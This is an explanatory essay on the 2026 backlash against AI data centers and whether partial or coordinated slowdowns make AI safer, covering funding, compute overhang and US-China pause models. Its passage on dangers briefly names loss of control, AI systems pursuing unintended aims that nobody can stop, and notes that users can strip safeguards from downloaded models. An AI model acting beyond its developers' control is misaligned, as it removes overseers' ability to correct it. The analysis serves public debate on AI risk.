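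Others went ahead with less caution. In 2022 a start-up called Make Sunsets released sulfur dioxide from balloons in Mexico without asking the government, which then announced a ban on such experiments. Another company, Stardust, raised $60 million in 2025 to develop reflective particles. Investors might have backed it even if the Harvard balloon had flown. Still, opponents had stopped a university team that published its plans and answered to an advisory committee, and they had much less influence over private companies.

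The Harvard team behind SCoPEx needed a launch site, which one company could refuse to provide. An AI safety experiment runs on rented chips, usually without any announcement, so opponents would struggle to find anyone who could cancel it. They could more easily reuse the argument against SCoPEx, whose critics feared that research on a remedy would make people worry less about the cause. Someone who wants frontier training to stop could say the same of safety research, since a company that appears to be making its models safe can more easily justify building them.

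### More money and more jobs

Public fear could also help safety research by leading donors to give, graduates to apply and legislators to require tests. Funding is growing fast. Manifund, which runs a platform for charitable grants, has compiled what the main funders of AI safety gave in 2025 and expected to give in 2026.

| Funder | Donated in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
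| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | Not given | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders | About $32 million | About $138 million |

The total would rise from about $570 million to $1.85 billion, but the real increase is probably smaller. Some money is counted twice because these funders give to one another. Coefficient Giving's $1 billion is for catastrophic risks in general, not just those from AI. The OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalizing more than $130 million in grants but had not published a list of them by November 1.

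Manifund doesn't attribute the growth to public concern, and the donors' histories suggest other causes. Coefficient Giving's main funders are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. The Survival and Flourishing Fund began with money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. All three were paying for work on AI risk years before data centers became unpopular. A severe backlash could even reduce some of the funding, because the OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI and would have less to give away if public hostility lowered the company's value.

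The Survival and Flourishing Fund also shows that a donor can share some of the protesters' aims while avoiding the angriest of them. Tallinn's priorities include data center certification, speed limits on AI and off-switches. But the organization that runs the fund's grant rounds says it won't work with people who spread messages advocating violence and doesn't want to recommend work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen public AI discourse".

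Hiring in AI safety grew before the backlash did. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that the equivalent of 400 people worked full time on AI safety in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025. The number of technical researchers doubled from 300 to 600, while the number of people in other roles, such as policy, rose from 100 to 500. The count missed some organizations, so the true numbers are higher. FAR.AI, a technical group, announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that it had secured more than $30 million in commitments during 2025. For most of the period from 2022 to 2025, Americans were far less hostile to data centers than they later became, so their opposition can't explain much of this growth.

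Demand for auditors may matter more from now on because of the Illinois law and the White House accord. Auditors need many of the same skills as safety researchers. If, for illustration, each of the six companies in the accord needed 20 technical auditors, they would need 120 in total, equal to a fifth of the number of technical researchers counted in 2025. New graduates could fill some of those jobs, but at first audits might take experienced people away from research.

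Outside safety researchers need a developer's permission to study its unreleased models, and a developer worried about lawsuits or bad publicity may become less willing to let them look for faults. Donors can pay for salaries and rented chips, but they can't buy this access.

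## Whether slowing only some parts makes AI safer

By December 2026 the backlash had blocked data centers and restricted some AI products, while frontier training continued almost unaffected. Whether this partial slowdown makes AI safer depends on which parts of development slow down and which danger one wants to avoid.

Most worries about advanced AI concern three dangers. Misuse means using AI to do serious harm, for example with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Loss of control means AI systems pursue aims their developers never intended and nobody can stop them. Concentration of power means a few companies or governments gain lasting control over everyone else. More time for safety research would help with misuse and loss of control, but much less with concentration of power.

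### Four ways of slowing down

- **Less building, unchanged research.** Opponents block data centers, and companies protect their next models by giving users less compute.
- **Less consumer use, unchanged training.** Laws, lawsuits or boycotts restrict products, but companies keep training.
- **Slower progress in one country.** The United States, for example, halts construction or training while China continues.
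- **Slower progress everywhere.** The leading countries hold back together.

The table gives the likely effects of each pattern.

| Pattern | Misuse | Loss of control | Concentration of power | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less building, unchanged research | Slightly less, because heavy use costs more | Little change | More | Days or weeks |
| Less consumer use, unchanged training | Less while the limits last | Little change, though outsiders find fewer faults | More | Almost none |
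| Slower progress in one country | Less at first, perhaps more later | Less until a rival catches up | Shifts toward the rival | Months, perhaps a year |
| Slower progress everywhere | Fewer new dangerous abilities | Less, if safety research continues | Depends on who enforces the limits | Possibly years |

Limits on products affect misuse most directly, but they can take tools away from defenders as well as attackers. The June 2026 shutdown of Fable and Mythos, for example, also cut off people who protect computer systems.

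A slowdown in one country could increase misuse later. If the leading developers stop, a developer a few months behind may catch up and release a similar model for anyone to download. Users can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model.

### What the public would stop seeing

Masley thinks blocking data centers is a bad way to make AI safer, because it makes AI slower, more expensive and less available to ordinary people while the training that worries him continues. As the models improve, the public's firsthand understanding of what they can do falls further behind. He thinks the easiest way to see why advanced AI could be dangerous is to watch the models improve, and people who refuse to use them miss this.

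He is probably right that companies short of chips would cut back on serving users before cutting their most important research. But the effect on public awareness has been too small to notice so far. ChatGPT kept gaining users in 2026 while opponents were getting data centers canceled at a record rate. A worse shortage would probably still leave most people with a chatbot, but a weaker one than paying customers get.

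It is also unclear whether using AI makes people take its dangers more seriously. Heavy users in the Annenberg survey were much less pessimistic about AI than nonusers, but people who like AI are more likely to use it, so the survey can't show how using AI affects opinions. Still, someone who drafts emails with a chatbot every day may learn that it is capable without becoming more afraid of it.

The argument applies more strongly to limits on consumer products. A law that kept the best models away from the public would widen the gap without delaying any training run. Governments could narrow the gap by testing unreleased models and publishing the results, but the American tests are voluntary.

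### Who gets the chips when they run short

Gradient Flow, a newsletter about AI, argues that if demand for compute keeps exceeding supply, banks, technology companies and governments will outbid start-ups and individuals for the best systems. Employers might then have AI that can replace their workers, while the workers can afford only weaker versions. The newsletter also gives the counterargument that developers may reserve their best models for large customers even if compute is plentiful, because of cost or safety.

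Scarcity would also favor developers that own their chips. Google held roughly a quarter of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Epoch AI estimates that Google's laboratory, Google DeepMind, used only about a tenth of the world's running chips. Google could therefore more than double DeepMind's compute without opening new data centers, by taking chips from its advertising systems and cloud customers. Anthropic rents much of its compute and would have to outbid other customers to get more.

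If local bans left only a handful of AI developers, those developers could agree to slow down more easily than 20 could, and regulators would have fewer to watch. But each developer would be richer and harder for a government to refuse. Someone who mainly fears concentration of power therefore has more reason to dislike local bans than someone who mainly fears loss of control.

### How large a compute overhang could be

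A compute overhang is the potential for fast progress that builds up while a limit holds back one input, and that developers can use once the limit ends. The usual example is a legal ban on training. If companies kept installing chips during the ban, they would have far more compute when it ended and could quickly make several years' progress.

A ban on new data centers limits compute itself, so it produces a different and probably smaller overhang. Chips could still pile up in warehouses. Suppose compute would normally triple each year, and buyers store every chip they can't install during a two-year freeze. By the end, they would have eight units of compute in storage for every unit that was running at the start, so compute could in theory jump ninefold once the freeze lifted.

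Few companies would pay for chips that earn nothing for two years. A chip stored that long would also do only 56 percent as much work per watt as a new one, if compute per watt kept improving at OpenAI's 2025 rate. Electricity is scarce, so a developer would rather connect new chips. The developer would also need a data center to put them in, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that an American data center takes about 24 months to get from approval to running chips. Developers that used the freeze to secure land and power could build many sites at once afterward, but compute would still rise over a year or two.

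Better algorithms don't deteriorate or need storage. By one estimate, they have recently improved about 3.5-fold a year, and two years at that pace would let the same chips do about 12 times as much. But developers would use most improvements on their existing chips as they found them. Only methods that need very large training runs would have to wait for the freeze to end.

Even a large overhang doesn't necessarily make a pause worse than no pause. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that stops its research while its compute keeps growing. In the model, a powerful AI system adds some danger every month it exists, and each step to a stronger system adds a further fixed amount. After the pause, the developer takes the same steps it would have taken without one, but spends fewer months at each level because it has more compute.

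Gan's example covers the period between AI that automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top human experts at almost everything. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, figures Gan borrows from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to illustrate the model. A 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance by almost 5 percentage points, even if safety researchers learn nothing. A pause that begins after about month 13 raises the chance, because a dangerous system is already running while the developer waits.

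That result assumes a step is no more dangerous when a developer takes it quickly. People who fear an overhang believe rushing causes mistakes, and if they are right, the catch-up could add more danger than the pause removed. The developer could also choose not to rush. If its compute quadrupled during a year's pause, it could keep its original pace with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and spend the rest on safety research. A developer with a rival close behind might rush anyway.

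### Where the construction would go

A data center that leaves an American county may end up in a country with weaker oversight. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modeled the returns on a 100-megawatt data center in ten countries, not including China, and found that speed mattered more than taxes or electricity prices. A one-year delay costs an American site about $550 million, or 5.5 percent of its lifetime value, and drops the United States from second place to fifth, behind the United Arab Emirates, Finland, Canada and India.

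Three of those four are democracies, so displacement is less alarming than its critics suggest. The Emirates are the worrying case, but war has made them a riskier place to build. If the conflict with Iran delayed construction in the Emirates by a year and raised building and insurance costs, they would rank sixth in the model.

The location of a data center doesn't settle who controls the AI inside it either. An American company that trains a model in Finland is still subject to American law, and the order against Fable and Mythos applied to the models wherever their users were. But the host government gains some influence, because it could inspect or seize the chips, or ask for access to a model in exchange for land and power. Asterisk similarly argues that the United States would lose the leverage it gets from having the data centers on its own soil.

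The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Sanders, 2026) would bar exports of computer hardware for AI data centers to any country without comparable laws, to keep data centers from moving abroad. Those laws would have to cover things like union jobs and electricity bills as well as safety reviews, so even Finland might not qualify. Asterisk objects that this would use up a temporary American advantage in chips on demands unrelated to AI safety, and that long-lasting export controls push other countries to develop their own chips.

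China is a more serious concern than displaced buildings, because it has its own developers. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's assumptions that a follower country is six months behind the leader and would need about 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. Catching up would take that long because the follower gets 81 percent of its initial progress by learning from the leader's work and has less to learn as the gap closes. A follower with as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months.

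By these numbers, the United States could stop for some months without losing its lead, but not for years. A badly timed slowdown could also increase the risk of catastrophe. In Gan's model, a monthly cap on risk makes the leader less likely to cause a catastrophe but makes one more likely overall, because the cap slows the leader mainly toward the end, when the follower can catch up at a dangerous level of ability.

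### Smaller and more scattered sites

Masley thinks regulators are lucky that frontier training needs a few enormous campuses, which give off so much heat that they are easy to find. Pressure to spread computing across smaller buildings, or to put it in space, would make training runs harder to locate.

Some local rules encourage companies to build smaller data centers. Several Ohio towns ban only those above 25 megawatts, so a company could replace a one-gigawatt campus with 40 25-megawatt sites. This would work well for inference but badly for training, so a company that loses a training campus has good reason to look for another big site.

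Inspectors could also count chips instead of buildings, since only a few companies make the most advanced chips. Scattering is therefore a minor problem as long as frontier training needs large campuses, but it would become a major one if developers learned to train equally well across dozens of small sites.

### Why any loss of compute might help

Many people who fear loss of control still support blocking data centers. They think aligning very capable AI is so hard that researchers need as much time as they can get, and that less compute means slower AI progress. Developers with less compute would train smaller models and run fewer of the experiments that improve their algorithms.

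Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, put this argument into equations. They measure ability by the length of the software tasks an AI system can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. Ability depends on training compute multiplied by *A*, the efficiency of the algorithms. Experiments improve *A*, but new ideas get harder to find, so in the long run

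*growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of experimental compute*

Here *λ* measures how much extra experiments help and *β* how quickly ideas get harder to find. If compute for training and for experiments both grow at rate *g*, then

*growth of ability = k × (1 + λ/β) × g*

where *k* measures how strongly ability responds to better training. Halving *g* therefore halves the growth of ability. With their estimate of 0.95 for *λ/β*, lost experiments cause almost half of the slowdown. Including human researchers, whose numbers would keep growing, reduces the effect only slightly, from 50 percent to about 45.

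Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of the theory on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within each family have similar algorithms but different amounts of compute. Ability rose with compute roughly as the equations require, though it leveled off somewhat for the largest models. Whitfill and colleagues call the evidence consistent with the theory but not decisive. Their equations also rule out rapid progress by AI researchers without more chips, so anyone who expects such progress soon should expect less from a freeze.

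*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), however, found that limiting every researcher to eight H100 chips would have ruled out only about half of the algorithmic improvements it catalogs. But this count treats minor and major improvements equally, and the value of some of the best methods becomes clear only in large training runs. Researchers at MIT found that switching from an older kind of network to a modern transformer increased efficiency 6-fold in a tiny training run and 26-fold in a run 30 times larger. A researcher with eight chips might discover such a method without learning how important it was.

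The timing of a freeze could matter as much as its length. A model from the AI Futures Project forecasts when AI companies would rather lose all their human programmers than stop using AI to write software. In one run, stopping the growth of compute at the start of 2027 delayed that point from 2030 to 2039. Stopping it two years later caused only about a year's delay, because developers already had most of the compute they needed. The exact dates are unreliable. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) warns that changing a single parameter can move the forecast from 2028 to 2049. But it is plausible that a later freeze would cause less delay, which weakens the case for a freeze that Congress might take years to pass.

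Supporters also hope that a data center ban would discourage people from working on advanced AI, and that a country willing to adopt one would accept further limits later. Some opponents of advanced AI worry that a ban would drive companies toward methods that need less compute and might be harder to control. But most known alternatives would also benefit from large numbers of chips, so a shortage should slow them too.

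Even so, a single local ban would do little for safety. If a county's ban delays training by a day, safety researchers gain a day at most. The argument for slowing whatever can be slowed depends on either many local bans that developers can't get around or a national freeze.

### If the United States and China slowed down together

A joint slowdown avoids the main objection to a national one, because neither country falls behind. The AI Futures Project has proposed that the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centers.

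In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan asks how long such a pause could last before cheating became too tempting. Each country needs time to respond if it catches the other secretly training a stronger model. Both keep adding chips during the pause, so the longer it lasts, the faster a cheater could advance and the less time the other side would have to react. In Gan's example, the trailing country would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause but fewer than six after two years. As that time shrinks, preventing cheating takes more monitoring, and after about 19 months it would take so much that the agreement would no longer be worth keeping. Matched safety research in both countries extends that to 25 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to almost 32. All of these fall well short of five years, but they depend on invented payoffs.

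The time to respond shrinks only because compute keeps growing. A pause on training that also stopped data center construction in both countries should therefore last longer and would leave a smaller overhang at the end. Data center bans could be much more useful as part of such an agreement than on their own.

An agreement would not prevent concentration of power, because the two governments would decide who could use the most advanced AI and might keep it for themselves.

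Some of the people building frontier AI want to prepare for a joint slowdown. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published a statement calling on the American government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. Its signatories include chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. By August 2026 Senator Sanders wanted to halt the technology itself and not just data centers, but Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) found other possible presidential candidates avoiding the question. Ocasio-Cortez's chief of staff pointed to her data center bill and would not comment on a halt.

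### A two-year American freeze

Suppose the United States freezes data center construction for two years. At the start, the world has 100 units of AI compute, with 75 in the United States, 15 in China and 10 elsewhere. The American share comes from Phillips-Robins and colleagues, and the rest is a rough assumption. American developers can use the 85 units outside China. Without the freeze, they would have 765 units after two years if compute tripled every year, as it did in 2025.

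The starting case rests on these assumptions:

- **Existing capacity.** Construction stops at once, but companies can put better chips in existing American buildings, which adds a third to the compute there each year.
- **Foreign building.** Sites outside the United States and China open as planned, and nobody adds to the plans.
- **Algorithms.** They either slow down in proportion to compute, as in the long run of Whitfill and colleagues' model, or keep improving 3.5-fold a year.

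After two years the American buildings would have 133 and the foreign sites 90, for a total of 223. Normal growth would have reached that level in less than 11 months, so compute would be 13 months behind. If algorithms improved proportionally more slowly, AI progress would also be 13 months behind. If algorithms kept improving at their old pace, AI progress would be about six months behind, because compute accounts for a little under half of progress at these rates.

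| Change to the starting case | American developers' compute after two years | Delay if algorithms slow too | Delay if algorithms keep their pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 223 | 13 months | 6 months |
| Half of the blocked capacity opens abroad | 494 | 5 months | 2 months |
| No better chips, and no growth abroad | 85 | 24 months | 11 months |
| Projects already under way can finish | 765 | None yet | None yet |

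The assumption about algorithms roughly halves the delay. Exempting projects already under way removes it for the first two years, because a data center that opens in that time would usually have been approved before the freeze. The shortage would instead come in the third and fourth years. By then developers would have had two years' warning, about as long as it takes to build a data center in the Emirates.

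Senator Sanders's bill avoids that weakness. Under it, construction and upgrades may not "commence or proceed", so work on half-built sites would stop and existing sites couldn't get better chips. Together with the bill's export ban, this brings it closest to the row with no growth.

The risk of losing the lead to China is also greatest in that row. If Chinese compute tripled each year, it would pass the American developers' 85 after about 19 months and reach 135 after two years, still well below the 223 of the starting case. If it only doubled each year, it would reach 60 after two years. The export ban makes slower Chinese growth more likely, but the bill's moratorium has no end date, and even at the slower rate China would pass 85 after two and a half years. Chinese models could catch up sooner than Chinese compute, since Gan's follower needs only a year to catch up with a leader that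 has stopped.

So the speed of China's growth can determine whether a freeze makes AI safer or more dangerous, at least for those who think Chinese developers would be less careful. The other assumption that can reverse the result is how much safety researchers learn in the extra time. Asterisk asks Senator Sanders what he would do with that time. In Gan's first model, one rule stretches the dangerous 18 months to 30. If safety research produced nothing, the rule would raise the chance of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points, because the world would spend longer with dangerous systems. In the versions where research works, similar rules lower the chance by 15 to 71 points, but those rules also reserve a minimum share of compute for safety. A construction freeze reserves none, and a developer short of chips might take them from its safety team.
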